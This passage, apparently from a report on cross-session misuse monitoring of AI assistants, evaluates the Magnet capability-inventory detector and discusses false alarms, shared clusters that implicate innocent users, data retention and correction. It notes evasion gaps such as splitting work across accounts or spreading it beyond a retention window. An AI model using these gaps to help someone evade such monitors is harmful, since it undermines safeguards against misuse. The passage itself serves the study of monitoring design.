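where v₁ to vₙ are the lists of marks from each session and V is the user's inventory. If one session gives 1, 0, 0 and another gives 0, 0, 1, the inventory is 1, 0, 1. A third session that repeats the first changes nothing. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the capabilities for any attack, so a reviewer can see, for example, that the user has two of the three components of phishing.

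Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with one that keeps the 20 most suspicious messages, based on Azarafrooz's approach. They used 336 scenarios. The published percentages match an even split of 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios, which gives the counts in this table:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
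|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 | 95.5% |

Both detectors with a memory across sessions did far better than the one without. Magnet's lead over the 20-message memory is only five attacks, which could be due to chance.

Another test supports the same caution. Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages up to 25 times to see whether the copies would crowd out other evidence. The 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% at 25 copies, after peaking at 71% at 15. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Copies cannot remove anything from an inventory, so Magnet's recall presumably varied because the language model marked the same material differently. This variation is larger than Magnet's three-point lead in the main test.

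Like Corll's filter, Magnet would have much lower precision where attacks are rare. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The harmless half included failed attack attempts as well as ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so some of the false alarms may have involved people who were trying to do harm. But random conversations are easier to recognize as harmless than those of a web developer, who might need login forms, email code and hosting instructions for legitimate work.

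Magnet never deletes a capability from a user's record, because the user may still have what the assistant supplied. Mishra and colleagues' record of disclosed details never shrinks for the same reason. But errors and innocent matches also accumulate. Suppose Magnet flags anyone with at least three of the five capabilities for an attack, and each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of adding each one. An honest user would have a 0.7% chance of being flagged within 20 sessions, 31% within 100 and 92% within 300. If Magnet used only the last 30 sessions, the chance at any given time would be about 2%, but an attacker could then spread the work over a longer period.

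The tests covered two kinds of harm. Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. It also links evidence by user ID, so it would miss someone who divides the work among accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest studying other ways to link evidence, such as payment details, devices and internet addresses.

### When the evidence belongs to someone else

Grouping evidence by account makes it fairly clear who produced it, unless people share the account. An IP address is less reliable, since everyone in an office or university may appear to use the same one. The stateful monitor's clusters are based on what people ask, so they can combine requests from strangers.

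For example, 40 students might work on the same security exercise from their own accounts. If each request scored 0.45, any five would trigger the second model. It would then receive requests about the same attack from five accounts, which its instructions treat as strong evidence. The monitor would count the five requests as separate evidence even though they all came from one innocent assignment. Removing duplicates would help only if the students used similar wording.

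False alarms of this kind would fall mainly on people whose work resembles an attack. The false-positive rate of 1.47% is an average over all harmless conversations. If all of these alarms fell on the 5% of conversations that involved legitimate security work, the monitor would flag 29% of those. These users could not clear themselves by behaving well, and might not be able to explain the suspicion, since the evidence would include other people's requests.

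A mistaken flag does the most harm when it leads to a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. In the previous half-year, 1,700 of 52,000 appeals (about 3%) succeeded. These figures cover bans for all reasons, not just those based on evidence joined across sessions or accounts. They also don't show what share of bans were wrong, because appeals from January to June equalled only 3.5% of bans.

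### Retention and correction

AI companies already limit how long they keep the evidence. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them, according to its *Covered Models*. Its stated reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, also with exceptions.

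Such a limit acts as a sliding time window. It may be long enough for many campaigns. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. But by the end of a three-month campaign, most of the evidence would have fallen outside the window.

A monitor's conclusions can remain after the text behind them is deleted. Under an older Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept flagged prompts from some services for up to two years but safety classification scores for seven. A score could therefore outlast its prompt by at least five years, during which nobody could check whether it had been right. Magnet's inventory would raise the same problem if the marks remained after the conversations were deleted. A retention rule would have to cover scores, clusters and inventories as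 well as text. It would also have to specify whether new activity by one user can extend how long another user's old items are kept.

Someone must also be able to look at the evidence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight financial institutions that worked with Anthropic on its storage rules wanted to know who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log records every access.

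*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for patterns across a business customer's interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of the risk. The customer receives the full alert and can appeal by sharing the relevant content. This protects privacy, but OpenAI can't examine the content behind a mistaken alert unless the customer provides it. If an alert drew on several customers' data, no customer could see all the evidence without access to the others' conversations.

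If a reviewer finds that a student's request was innocent and restores the account, but leaves the request in the cluster's shared memory, it will continue to count against the other 39 students. The monitor would need to remove the request, recalculate the cluster's total and recheck any earlier decisions that relied on the request. It would therefore have to record which items contributed to each decision and keep that record while the decision remained in force.
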